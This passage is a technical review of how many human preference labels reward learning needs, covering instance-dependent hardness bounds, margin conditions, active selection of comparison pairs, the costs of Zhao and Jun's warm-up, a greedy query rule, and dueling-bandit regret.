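### The hardness of an instance

For each suboptimal response, let Δ be its suboptimality gap and γ the noise measure for its comparison with the best response. The hardness of the instance is

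H = the largest value of γ/Δ² over all prompts and suboptimal responses.

Chen and Tan prove that the expected shortfall of RL-LOW is at most exp(−n/(C·H)) for all sufficiently large n, where C depends only on L. About C·H·ln(1/ε) labels are therefore enough to reduce the expected shortfall to ε, and this number grows with the inverse square of the gap, as it does for a single pair.

Suppose A, B and C have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and the labels are split evenly between A–B and B–C. The ratio γ/Δ² is 2/0.25 = 8 for B and 4/1 = 4 for C, so H is 8. If only a tenth of the labels compare A with B, the ratio for B rises to 40 and the bound requires five times as many labels, because the extra B–C labels don't help separate A from B.

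The proof bounds the probability that a suboptimal response is ranked above the best one. The estimated difference between them averages close to Δ and fluctuates by about √(γ/n), so a reversal has probability of order exp(−nΔ²/(Cγ)). Summing these probabilities over all prompts and responses bounds the shortfall. For large n, the term that falls most slowly dominates the sum and determines H.

The long run can begin only at a very large n. The sum has a term for every suboptimal response, so n has to exceed roughly C·H times the logarithm of the number of responses. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, this logarithm is about 1,080.

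The slowest term can also be too small to matter in practice. Suppose 1,000 equally common prompts have the same γ, with a gap of 1 on 999 of them and 0.01 on the last. The last prompt makes H 10,000 times larger, but it can add at most 0.00001 to the average shortfall. H describes the decline only after the shortfall has fallen below that level.

The constants are large as well. Even if rewards never differ by more than 1, C exceeds 300,000 in the proof as written, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives about 9 for a majority vote on one pair with margin 1. For that pair, the proof applies only after more than 600,000 labels. C also grows like the fourth power of the curvature constant. Half of that exponent comes from one loose step, which replaces the steepest slope of the log vote ratio with a number close to its square.

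In simulation, the method does well with far fewer labels. Chen and Tan used two prompts with ten responses each, five features, gaps in steps of 0.05, and equal numbers of labels on all pairs. Over 200 runs, RL-LOW had a larger average shortfall than pessimistic maximum likelihood in small samples and a smaller one above about 150 labels. They did not test maximum likelihood without the pessimism penalty, so the result doesn't show whether RL-LOW did better because of its weights or because it isn't pessimistic on a well-covered dataset.

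### How much the lower bound covers

To rule out methods that ignore the labels, Chen and Tan pair each instance with an alternative that has the same prompts, responses, features and dataset shares but different true weights. In the alternative, the response that was hardest to separate from the best one overtakes it. Of all such alternatives, they choose the one that is hardest to detect from the labels. The hardness of this alternative is between H and 8H.

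For large n, every method's expected shortfalls on the two instances sum to at least exp(−n/(C′·H)), where C′ again depends on L. So no guarantee that holds on every instance can replace H in the exponent with a smaller power of H.

The result covers only instances whose largest γ/Δ² is at least four times every other one, and the written proof needs a factor of sixteen. This condition ensures that the change of weights doesn't also reverse other rankings. The example with ratios 8 and 4 fails it, and so does any dataset with two equally hard comparisons. The restriction is therefore severe when there are thousands of prompts. It may well be an artefact of the proof, but nobody has shown that the bound holds without it.

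The upper and lower bounds match in their dependence on H but not in their constants. In the written proofs, C is more than 400,000 times C′ when rewards differ by at most 1, and C/C′ grows like e^(10L). As a result, H can understate the difference between datasets. In the earlier example, responses X and Y beat a weak response W by 10 and 11. The ratio γ/Δ² for X is 4 if half the labels compare X with W and half compare Y with W, and 1 if all of them compare X with Y. By this measure the direct comparison needs a quarter as many labels, but the earlier calculation gave about 400,000 labels for the indirect route and 29 for the direct one. The two results differ because H accounts for gaps and coverage but not for how one-sided the compared pairs are.

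### Comparisons that the data do not span

Suppose rewards depend on accuracy and politeness, and every labelled pair differs only in politeness. A new prompt has two equally polite responses, one more accurate than the other. Two reward functions that differ only in whether they reward or penalise accuracy predict the same labels but disagree about which response is better. Whichever response a method picks is the wrong one under one of these functions, and more labels of the same kind can't help.

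Chen and Tan call an instance consistent if the labelled feature differences span every feature difference between two responses to the same prompt. For every inconsistent instance, they construct a second instance with the same label probabilities. The total shortfall over the two instances stays above a positive constant, however large n is.

A dataset can also span every direction and still be nearly useless. In Zhu and colleagues' four-response example, only one of the n labels gives evidence about the first feature. Once n exceeds 100, H equals n, so the exponent n/H stays at 1 and more labels don't improve the bound. Whenever that one label is wrong, RL-LOW makes the same mistake as maximum likelihood. The example is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that each pair's share of the dataset stays fixed as n grows.

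Something similar happens when the pairs come from a starting model that rarely produces good responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a worst-case argument with two responses, in which the starting model is unlikely to produce the better one even once. If a model produces the best response once in 10,000 samples, a dataset of 1,000 pairs has an 18% chance of containing it.

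### How both rates can be right

When all the rewards are close together, m labels on a pair give a log vote ratio with variance about 4/m. The estimated difference between two responses then has variance 4γ/n, and the expected shortfall from choosing between them is at most about

Δ · exp(−nΔ² / (8γ)).

This is the earlier bound for a single pair, with n/γ in place of n. It is largest at an intermediate gap, because a wrong choice loses little reward when the gap is small and is rare when the gap is large. The maximum is 1.21·√(γ/n), at Δ = 2√(γ/n).

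The table compares this maximum with the bound at a fixed gap of 0.2. It uses γ = 4, so H = 100 at that gap.

| Labels | Bound at a gap of 0.2 | Largest bound over all gaps | Gap that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 1,600 | 0.027 | 0.061 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 | 0.0013 | 0.038 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000007 | 0.024 | 0.040 |

At 400 labels (n = 4H), a gap of 0.2 is the worst case, so knowing the gap doesn't improve the bound. The exponential rate helps only when n is well above 4H. By 10,000 labels, the bound for a gap of 0.2 is more than 30,000 times smaller than the worst-case bound.

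Chen and Tan use the same maximisation to show that RL-LOW also has a worst-case guarantee of order 1/√n, which holds for every n. It improves slightly on the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues, which gains a factor of √(log n) when converted into a bound on the expected shortfall. However, the new bound sums a term for every suboptimal response, so it can be much larger when there are many. Bounds of the form √(coverage/n) remain the standard worst-case result. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) derives one for annotators who compare whole sequences of actions.

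### Many prompts, few near-ties

Real datasets have many prompts, and their gaps may not all exceed some minimum. Suppose each prompt has two responses, and the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The shortfall on each prompt shrinks exponentially, but more slowly when the gap is smaller. Averaging the bound over all the gaps gives about 4γ/n. This 1/n rate is faster than the worst-case rate but much slower than exponential.

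With 768 features, γ averages 768 over the labelled pairs. If we take that as the typical value, the average shortfall reaches 0.01 after about 310,000 labels, compared with 11 million if every prompt has the worst possible gap. If there are 10,000 prompts with evenly spaced gaps, the smallest gap is 0.0001 and H is about 77 billion, so the exponential decline would start only after some 300 billion labels. For a dataset like this, the proportion of near-ties is much more informative to a developer than the smallest gap.

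A margin condition limits that proportion. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) states it in terms of the probability that an annotator prefers the best response to a given alternative. The share of prompts on which this probability is at most 1/2 + t must not exceed a constant times t^q, where q = α/(1 − α) and α lies between 0 and 1. Evenly spread gaps correspond to q = 1, or α = 1/2. A larger α means fewer near-ties, and as α approaches 1 the condition approaches a minimum-gap requirement.

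Luo and colleagues bound the shortfall using E, the mean squared error of the fitted rewards. They split the prompts at a gap of η. Prompts with smaller gaps make up a share of about η^q, and the loss on each is about η. On the remaining prompts, a wrong choice requires a reward error of about η, and at most a share E/η² of prompts can have errors that large. Choosing η to balance the two contributions gives a shortfall of order E^(1/(3 − 2α)), compared with E^(1/3) without a margin condition.

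Comparing with E^(1/3) overstates the benefit of the margin condition, because the average shortfall is at most √(2E) even without it. When a fitted model picks the wrong response, it scores that response at least as high as the best one. The shortfall on that prompt therefore can't exceed the sum of the model's errors on the two responses, and averaging over prompts gives the √(2E) bound. The rate of Luo and colleagues improves on this bound only when α exceeds 1/2.

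A more careful split does better for every α above 0. On the close prompts, we can bound the loss by the reward error instead of η. On the others, a mistake requires a reward error comparable to the gap, so the loss is at most twice the squared error divided by η. Balancing the two bounds gives E^(1/(2 − α)), a rate also known from classification theory.

| α | q | Power of E in Luo and colleagues' bound | Power of E with the more careful split |
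|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Approaching 1 | Unlimited | 1 | 1 |

For linear rewards with good coverage, E is of order d/n. The margin condition then improves the rate from 1/√n to at best 1/n, even when there is a minimum gap. The rate isn't exponential because a small mean squared error still allows large errors on a few prompts. Chen and Tan get an exponential rate by bounding the probability of a large error separately for each comparison.

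### What this means for neural networks

Luo and colleagues apply their bound to deep neural network reward models, without assuming that rewards are linear. E then falls like n^(−b/(d + 2b)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs and b measures how smooth the true reward is. This exponent is half the one the best methods achieve in ordinary regression with the same smoothness.

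With 10 inputs and b = 1, E falls like n^(−1/12). As α approaches 1, halving the bound on the shortfall takes about 4,000 times as many labels, compared with 17 million times as many at α = 1/2 and 69 billion times as many without a margin condition. A margin condition greatly reduces the increase in labels needed, but with 10 inputs even the smallest increase is impractical.

The theorem also specifies the size of the network. For 10 inputs, b = 1 and the 16,384 training labels in Luo and colleagues' experiments, the formulas give about 43,000 layers, each about 45,600 units wide. The networks they trained had between 3 and 13 layers, and many had a shortfall close to the lowest. The theorem further assumes that all prompts share one fixed set of responses, with enough comparisons to link them all. This suits a recommender system with a fixed catalogue better than a language model that writes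 new responses to each prompt.

To test the effect of unclear preferences, Luo and colleagues redrew the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training pairs at random between 0.4 and 0.6. The shortfall rose and became more variable as the share of redrawn pairs increased. They conclude that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. But the new probabilities did not depend on the true rewards, so the experiment shows the harm from unreliable labels on pairs that may have had a clear winner. When the rewards really are close, votes split almost evenly, and that split is accurate evidence of the small gap. Filtering the training data also can't make the margin condition true, because the condition concerns the prompts on which the policy will have to choose.

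### Assuming a gap for every candidate reward function

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, obtains an exponential rate for ordinary maximum likelihood without using RL-LOW's weights or assuming linear rewards. The pairs come from the starting model, and the shortfall is measured only for the response that the fitted model ranks highest. The key assumption is that the best response beats every other by at least Δ, both under the true reward function and under every reward function in the fitted class.

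This assumption is much stronger than it sounds. It implies that any two reward functions that differ by less than Δ/2 everywhere have the same best responses. If one can move continuously between any two functions in the class, then all of them have the same best responses, and finding those responses takes no labels. The usual linear class doesn't satisfy the assumption, because it includes θ = 0, which makes every response tie. The theorem is therefore informative only for classes that fall into separate pieces, such as a finite list of candidate reward functions.

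Kang also distinguishes the top-ranked response from the full randomised policy that results from training with a penalty for leaving the starting model. That policy depends on the scores of all responses, not only the best. Its loss relative to the ideal policy under the same penalty is roughly proportional to the squared reward error, and the known guarantee is of order 1/n. A reward model may therefore identify the best responses with far fewer labels than the policy trained on it needs to stabilise.

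### When wider margins cost coverage

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that margins and coverage also determine how many pairs a model ranks correctly. A later paper by the same researchers, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), bounds this share for one common type of dataset. For any threshold k, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly is at least the share with margins above k, minus an estimation error divided by both k² and a measure of coverage. As with the margin condition, a few near-ties reduce accuracy only slightly.

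Each pair in these datasets contains the best of N sampled responses to a prompt and another response. Pukdee and colleagues show that the margins of the reward function learned from such pairs grow roughly in proportion to N. But coverage can shrink exponentially, because nearly every pair includes one of the very best responses and few pairs compare mediocre ones. On synthetic data, large N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10% more accurate than N = 8.

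They also trained reward models on responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with another reward model choosing the best response. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Human annotators would need to make more judgements for the smaller dataset, because finding the best of 16 responses by pairwise comparison takes 15 judgements. The total is 30,720 judgements for the smaller dataset and 8,192 for the larger one. Pukdee and colleagues put the number for each best response at log₂ N, or 4, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, not the number of comparisons. A large N saves human effort only if an annotator can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as may be possible with images.

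## Choosing which pairs to label

A fixed dataset often has plenty of labels on pairs with an obvious winner and too few on the comparison that determines how fast the error falls. A learner that chooses pairs as the labels come in can stop asking about the easy ones and use its remaining labels on the close ones. The number of labels this saves depends on how much the margins vary across pairs and on how many labels the learner needs to identify the close ones.

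### Ranking items that share no features

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, study n items that have no features at all. They score each item by τ, its probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from the other items. To find the top k, their algorithm compares every undecided item with a random opponent, updates each item's share of wins, and repeats. Once an item's share is clearly above that of the (k+1)th item, or clearly below that of the kth, the algorithm settles its place and stops asking about it. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is

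Σ 1/(τ_i − τ_{k+1})² over the top k items, plus Σ 1/(τ_k − τ_i)² over the rest.

The number of comparisons each item needs therefore depends on its own gap. Without adaptive choice, the best possible total is of order n·ln(n)/(τ_k − τ_{k+1})², so all n items need as many comparisons as the smallest gap requires. For 100 items with scores spaced 0.001 apart and k = 50, the adaptive method needs about 3.3 million comparisons and the non-adaptive one 100 million, leaving out constants and logarithms. The advantage disappears only if the top k items are all tied and the remaining items are all tied, because every gap is then equally small.

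Heckel and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same sum. It holds for every instance whose win probabilities all lie between 3/8 and 5/8, and for any method that is reliable over a somewhat larger class of instances. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* later extended this kind of result to full rankings in which some pairs are noisier than others.

None of this uses the BTL model. Heckel and colleagues prove that assuming BTL reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor when no comparison is too one-sided. This holds even though BTL links the pairs, so that if A usually beats C and B usually loses to C, A probably beats B. A method that only has to work on BTL instances still needs at least c·ln(1/(2δ)) times the sum above, where c is 0.164 when win probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, and 0.07 when they lie between 1/4 and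 3/4. Heckel and colleagues also show that for any scores that some table of win probabilities can produce, a BTL instance exists with the same scores, so assuming BTL doesn't exclude the hard cases.

The result is much weaker for one-sided comparisons. If reward differences can reach 5, c drops to about 0.0000024, and the lower bound rules out almost nothing. Structure does help in this case, because when the better item practically always wins, a sorting method finds the top item in about n·ln(n) comparisons, while the algorithm of Heckel and colleagues needs about n²·ln(n).

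Their simulations with ten items follow the same pattern. Their algorithm needed fewer comparisons than two competing algorithms designed for more structured models, except when the largest win probability was close to 1. Replacing some of the BTL probabilities with random numbers made the competing algorithms' failure rates very large, while their algorithm still found the best item.

This finding concerns only the BTL formula, in a class where every item has its own free reward. Features that items share can still save many comparisons.

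### Why the widest interval is the wrong target

Zhao and Jun return to rewards that are linear in features. Given a pool of response pairs and BTL annotators, they aim to find the correct sign of θ·z for every pair in the pool.

Earlier methods mostly use one of two classical criteria. A G-optimal design allocates labels to minimise the largest variance of any pair's predicted reward difference. A D-optimal design minimises the volume of the confidence region for the weights. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that, for ordinary linear regression, the same allocation achieves both. The method of Das and colleagues, whose guarantee is worst-case, follows the idea of G-optimality and always selects the pair with the widest confidence interval.

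Suppose the estimated reward difference is 2 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.4 for another. Choosing the pair with the widest interval would mean labeling the first, even though its interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5, so the sign is already clear and more labels would only improve the estimate of the difference's size. The second interval runs from −0.3 to 0.5 and includes zero, so the sign is still uncertain. Whether the sign is clear depends on the interval's width relative to the estimate's distance from zero.

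An experiment by Pukdee and colleagues also supports this. They multiplied a known reward function by different factors to make all the margins larger or smaller, then chose the weaker response in each pair to improve coverage. Coverage improved at every scale, but accuracy improved only when the margins were large. When the margins were small, they found that no amount of extra coverage made up for the ambiguity of the labels.

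### The design objective

For large samples, the variance of the estimated reward difference for a pair z after n labels is about zᵀH⁻¹z/n, where

H = Σ λ_z · σ′(θ·z) · zzᵀ.

Here λ_z is the share of labels that goes to pair z, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, which measures how informative each label is. The sign is safe once the half-width of the interval, a constant times the square root of this variance, is smaller than the margin |θ·z|. Solving for n gives a requirement proportional to zᵀH⁻¹z/(θ·z)². The pair with the largest requirement determines the total, and the learner can choose the shares to make that maximum as small as possible. This gives Zhao and Jun's measure of difficulty:

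ρ* = min over λ of max over z of zᵀH⁻¹z / (θ·z)².

The ratio resembles Chen and Tan's hardness H for fixed datasets, which also divides a variance by a squared gap. But ρ* covers every pair in the pool, not only comparisons with the best response. It also accounts for one-sided labels, and the learner chooses the shares.

Mason, Camilleri and colleagues (2021), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation*, had used the same kind of ratio for the related task of finding all points where an unknown function exceeds a threshold. This becomes Zhao and Jun's task when the points are pairs, the function is the reward difference and the threshold is zero, although the measurements in the 2021 paper are noisy numbers instead of choices. For linear functions, the 2021 paper proves a lower bound with this kind of ratio and gives an algorithm that nearly matches it.

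Zhao and Jun illustrate the benefit with d pairs that each depend on a different feature. The last pair has a small margin ε, and the others have a margin of 1. Each pair therefore has its own requirement, 1/(λ_z σ′(θ·z)(θ·z)²), and the best shares make these requirements equal. ρ* is then the sum of 1/(σ′(θ·z)(θ·z)²) over all pairs. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, each of the 99 clear pairs adds 5.09 to ρ*, and the near-tie adds 401.

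| Query design | Share of labels on the near-tie | Largest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for ρ* | 44% | 904.5 |
| Equal shares | 1% | 40,100 |
| G-optimal, weighted by the slope σ′ | 0.8% | 50,750 |

The G-optimal design gives the near-tie slightly fewer labels than the other pairs because each label on it carries more information about the size of its reward difference. However, determining the sign of that difference takes far more labels than it does for the other pairs. The optimal design uses 1/56 as many labels in total as the G-optimal one. If all 100 margins were 1, the two designs would be identical.

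Sometimes, though, it is better to label a pair with a larger margin than a near-tie. Suppose one pair has a margin of 1, and a second pair has a feature difference that points the same way but is a tenth as long, so its margin is 0.1. A label on the first pair gives about 79 times as much information about their common direction. Because the two margins have the same sign, determining one sign also determines the other. The optimal design therefore puts all the labels on the first pair, and the near-tie requires no extra labels. A margin requires many labels only when it is small compared with how precisely the available pairs can measure it.

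A pool with an exact tie has an infinite ρ*. Mason and colleagues avoid this by letting the user choose a tolerance, which replaces any smaller margin in the denominator. In the example, a near-tie with margin 0.001 would add 4 million to ρ*, but only 400 with a tolerance of 0.1. The method may then misclassify points with margins below the tolerance, but this does little harm in a reward model. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) similarly finds that, for items without features, an approximate ranking can be feasible when an exact one is not. Zhao and Jun's algorithm has no such tolerance.

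### How close ρ* is to the minimum

For the lower bound, Zhao and Jun consider every alternative set of weights that reverses at least one preference. A reliable method must collect enough labels to rule out each alternative, so the expected number of labels is at least ln(1/(2.4δ)) · T. Here T is the number of labels for the alternative hardest to rule out, under the best possible query design. In the 100-pair example, T is about 1,690, so the bound is about 3,600 labels at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

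They then prove that

ρ* ≤ T / (8κ_B),

where B is the largest reward difference in the pool and κ_B, the slope of the logistic function at B, is the inverse of the curvature constant. The factor 1/(8κ_B) is 0.64 when B is 1, but 19 when B is 5 and about 2,750 when B is 10.

The factor arises because the lower bound and ρ* measure the evidence against an alternative differently. The lower bound uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is at most an eighth of the squared change in the reward difference. ρ* uses the slope at the true reward difference, which can be as small as κ_B. A pool with a single pair shows how much of the discrepancy is real.

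| Margin | ρ* | T | ρ*/T | Largest ratio the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 401 | 801 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 9.0 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.93 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 19 |
| 10 | 220 | 1.4 | 153 | 2,750 |

ρ* falls as the margin grows to about 2.4, and then it rises again. At a margin of 10 it is more than half as large as for a near-tie of 0.1, although a handful of unanimous votes would settle the pair. The rise reflects the difficulty of estimating the size of the difference from one-sided votes, which finding the sign does not require. So ρ* describes the difficulty of a pool well when its margins are moderate. For pools with extremely one-sided pairs it can be far too pessimistic, and a design that minimises it would spend many labels on pairs whose order is obvious.

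### Eliminating pairs in rounds

The best share of labels for each pair depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so Zhao and Jun's first algorithm estimates the weights in stages. In a warm-up stage, it spreads labels according to a G-optimal design and fits initial weights. It then works in rounds, with a precision that starts at 1 and halves each round.

In each round, the algorithm uses the current weights to compute a query design for the pairs that are still undecided. It collects enough labels to estimate each undecided reward difference to within the round's precision, and refits the model to those labels. It then drops every pair whose estimated difference is larger in absolute value than the precision. With high probability, the estimated difference for a dropped pair has the correct sign, because the error is smaller than the estimate itself.

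A pair will drop out if its true margin is more than twice the precision and the estimates are as accurate as intended. In the example, the 99 clear pairs drop out by the third round, when the precision is 0.25, and the near-tie by the sixth, when the precision is about 0.03. Halving the precision quadruples the number of labels needed per undecided direction, but fewer pairs remain. If no other labels were needed, the total would be of order ρ* times the number of rounds times a logarithmic factor.

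When no pairs are left, the algorithm sends the full list of questions from the elimination rounds to the annotators again and fits the final reward model to the new answers alone. It does this because of a condition on its confidence interval, which Zhao and Jun take from Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*. The interval is valid only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels used in the fit. During the elimination rounds, the choice does depend on them, since a pair that looks close by chance gets more labels than one that does not. The new answers meet the condition because the list was fixed before they were collected.

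Doubling the number of labels is often better than the known alternative, which is to use intervals that remain valid under adaptive choice. Jun and colleagues note that these intervals are wider by a factor of about √d, so shrinking them to the same size takes about d times as many labels. Algorithms that only look for one best option don't need the second pass, because they return that option rather than a fitted model. For a reward model, the second pass requires annotators who can give fresh, independent answers about the same near-ties.

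### What the warm-up costs

The interval has another condition, which turns out to be much more expensive. It holds only after the labels have reduced the variance of every labelled pair below 1/γ(d), where

γ(d) = 64 · (d·ln 6 + ln((2 + m)/δ))

and m is the number of distinct pairs. To meet this condition, Zhao and Jun set the length of the warm-up at

N₀ = 3(1 + ω) · (1/κ₀) · d · γ(d) · ln(2m(2 + m)/δ).

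Here κ₀ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the pool, and the small number ω allows for rounding the shares to whole labels.

Zhao and Jun do not evaluate this formula, but their example contains the values needed to do so. With d = m = 100, δ = 0.05 and a largest margin of 1, 1/κ₀ is 5.09, γ(d) is 11,955 and the logarithm is 12.9. The product is about 236 million labels, or 240 million with ω = 0.02.

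That is 2.4 million labels per pair before the first elimination round. One could instead ignore the features and take a separate vote on each pair, using the confidence interval from *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* that stays valid under repeated checks. If each vote stops once its interval excludes an even split, with a failure probability of at most 0.0005 per pair, the 100 votes take roughly 41,000 labels in total. The warm-up therefore collects thousands of times more labels than this example requires. Voting does well here because the pairs share no features, and it would do worse in a large pool with few features.

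The elimination rounds have the same problem. Each round must meet the condition on the variances again with its own labels, so in the example each round uses at least as many labels as the warm-up. The near-tie would drop out after five rounds, and with the second pass the algorithm would use about 3 billion labels. The margins affect only the number of rounds, since the condition on the variances determines how many labels each round uses.

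The full theorem shows the same thing. Apart from a rounding term, it bounds the number of labels by an unspecified constant and a logarithm times

ℓ · (ρ* + ρ₀) + d · γ(d)/κ₀,

where ℓ is the number of rounds, and ρ₀ is 3γ(d) times the smallest achievable value of the largest zᵀH⁻¹z. Only ρ* has the squared margin in its denominator. In the example ρ* is 904.5, ρ₀ is 18.2 million and the last term is 6.1 million.

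ρ* would exceed ρ₀ only if the near-tie's margin were below about 0.0005. A majority vote on a pair that close takes around 100 million labels, and few developers would want to settle it. So at margins that matter in practice, this instance-dependent guarantee is dominated by terms that don't depend on the near-tie's margin. The last term increases as preferences become clearer. If the 99 clear pairs had margins of 5 instead of 1, the warm-up would rise from 240 million labels to about 7 billion.

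Part of the problem is a large constant. In the 2020 version of their paper, Jun and colleagues state the condition with γ(d) = d + ln(6(2 + m)/δ), which is 109 in the example instead of 11,955. The warm-up then takes about 2.2 million labels, and ρ* overtakes ρ₀ at margins below about 0.005. This is a large improvement, but it is still 50 times as many labels as voting pair by pair requires.

The condition may be too strict. In Jun and colleagues' experience, the largest variance has to be below some constant, but they found no case in which it has to shrink as d grows. They leave the best condition as an open question. If a variance of 1 were enough, the formula would give about 20,000 labels in the example, and ρ* would matter at realistic margins.

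Some dependence on the curvature constant may be harder to remove. When the goal is to find a single best option, Jun and colleagues construct instances with large gaps where the number of labels any method needs still grows with this constant. Their result does not cover ordering every pair.

### The greedy rule

Zhao and Jun's second algorithm is much simpler. At each step it computes, for every pair,

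half-width of the interval − |estimated reward difference|

and asks about the pair with the largest value. They call this quantity the remaining uncertainty. For the two pairs discussed earlier, 2 ± 1.5 has a remaining uncertainty of −0.5 and 0.1 ± 0.4 has one of 0.3, so the rule asks about the second. A negative value means that the interval excludes zero. The rule needs no warm-up, no bound on the slope and no optimisation over designs.

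The formula is the same as an earlier rule, the straddle, with the threshold set to zero. Bryan and colleagues introduced the straddle in 2005 to locate where a function crosses a threshold. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022) describes it as a multiple of the standard deviation minus the distance from the threshold. Bryan and colleagues found that it worked best among the rules they tried, but warned that all of them can take too many samples at the edges of the domain.

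In the example with one near-tie, Zhao and Jun show that the greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels, up to logarithms, while choosing the widest interval needs d/ε². A clear pair with margin 1 soon reaches a negative value, and the greedy rule stops selecting it. The width-based rule keeps cycling through all the pairs until the near-tie is settled.

The proof uses the confidence interval of Jun and colleagues even though the rule picks pairs based on earlier labels, and it omits a check of the condition on the variances. The gap is easy to repair in this example because no two pairs share a feature. An interval that is valid under repeated checks could replace the original one, though it would loosen the bound by a logarithmic factor. Shared features are the reason to use a reward model at all, but Zhao and Jun prove no label bound for the greedy rule on pools that have them.

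### Tests on recorded preferences

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, a public collection of human choices between two assistant responses. They used a frozen 2-billion-parameter language model, Gemma 2, to turn responses into features and fitted only the linear layer on top. For each method, they selected 50 pairs at a time, added the labels and refitted the weights. They averaged the results over 50 runs with different random splits into training and test pairs.

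The greedy rule had higher test accuracy than all five alternatives: random choice, the width-based method of Das and colleagues, D-optimal design, choosing the pair with the smallest estimated margin, and taking the first pair whose lower confidence limit falls below a threshold. D-optimal design did well at first and then improved slowly. Choosing the smallest estimated margin started slowly but nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun point out that their formula combines the two signals by favoring pairs with wide intervals and small estimated margins. Another version of the paper also reports tests on the UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets. The greedy rule again did best on UltraFeedback. On Nectar it led clearly at the start, but choosing the smallest estimated margin did about as well later.

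In these tests, unlike in the theory, each pair has only one recorded choice. Asking again returns the same answer, so a learner can't settle a near-tie by collecting more labels on it. The accuracy measure also compares predictions with a single recorded choice, which is almost random for a near-tie. Any advantage must therefore come mainly from what the model learns about other pairs from the chosen labels. The result supports the greedy rule as a heuristic, but it doesn't test the predicted number of labels.

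Freezing the language model also keeps the experiment close to the theory. Liu and colleagues note that design methods of this kind often rely on a local approximation to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks. If training changes the features, it also changes which pairs are informative.

Zhao and Jun then tested whether the fitted models choose better responses. For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, they sampled eight responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used each reward model to pick one. Two larger reward models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, scored the picks. The greedy rule did better on average than all five alternatives, at three label budgets and with both scoring models. Its lead was largest over the threshold rule and smaller over D-optimal design, and some of the confidence intervals include zero.

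The reported percentages can make small differences look large, because they divide the greedy rule's lead over an alternative by the alternative's gain over a random pick. If the alternative improves the judge's score by 0.02 over a random pick and the greedy rule improves it by 0.03, the reported improvement is 50%, although the scores differ by only 0.01. The judges are reward models, not people, so the test measures agreement with those models.

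### A synthetic test with a much shorter warm-up

Zhao and Jun tested the elimination algorithm only on synthetic data, with 100 pairs in 15 dimensions. They made 60 pairs easy, with margins from 0.61 to 1 and feature differences of length 1 in varied directions. The other 40 have margins of roughly 0.045 to 0.09 and feature differences of length 0.15. Apart from their component along the true weights, these 40 differences all lie along one direction.

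The version used in the experiments differs from the one in the theorem. Its warm-up uses 5d labels (75 here), whereas the stated formula gives about 6.5 million at 95% confidence. The precision shrinks by 30% each time instead of halving. The algorithm fits its weights to all the labels collected so far, with a penalty on large weights, and makes no second pass.

The outcome measure is the share of pairs whose estimated reward difference exceeds the estimated half-width of its interval, averaged over 50 runs. The algorithm beat all five alternatives at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Choosing the pair with the smallest estimated margin did by far the worst. It used most of its labels on the 40 hard pairs, which provide little information about the other directions, and the intervals for many easy pairs stayed wide.

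This reasonably demonstrates that focusing only on near-ties can fail and that weighing margins against variances avoids that failure. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm gets more preferences right. The half-width in the test is only about half the one in the theorem, and the test uses labels that the algorithm chose adaptively, so passing it doesn't provide the theorem's guarantee. The algorithm also tries to improve almost the same quantity that is being measured, while the width-based alternatives do not. Because the data are synthetic, the true preferences are known, so the share of pairs that each method ranks correctly would have been a more neutral score.

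## Learning a good policy while asking for labels

Zhao and Jun's learner can query any pair in its pool because nobody relies on the responses. A system that learns from its own users also has to give them good answers while it learns. Comparing a good response with a weak one uses a label and gives the user a worse answer.

### Regret and the dueling bandit

In each round, a prompt arrives, the learner shows two responses, and the user says which is better. Regret is the total shortfall of the responses shown over T rounds:

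regret(T) = sum over rounds of (r(best) − r(first)) + (r(best) − r(second)).

A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall approaches zero. The simplest version is the dueling bandit, where the prompt is always the same and there are A possible responses.

Komiyama and colleagues proved the classical gap-dependent lower bound for dueling bandits in 2015. It applies to any method whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on all instances. For large T, such a method must compare each suboptimal response with responses that beat it until the Kullback-Leibler divergences from these comparisons add up to about ln T. Each comparison's divergence is defined as in Zhao and Jun's lower bound.

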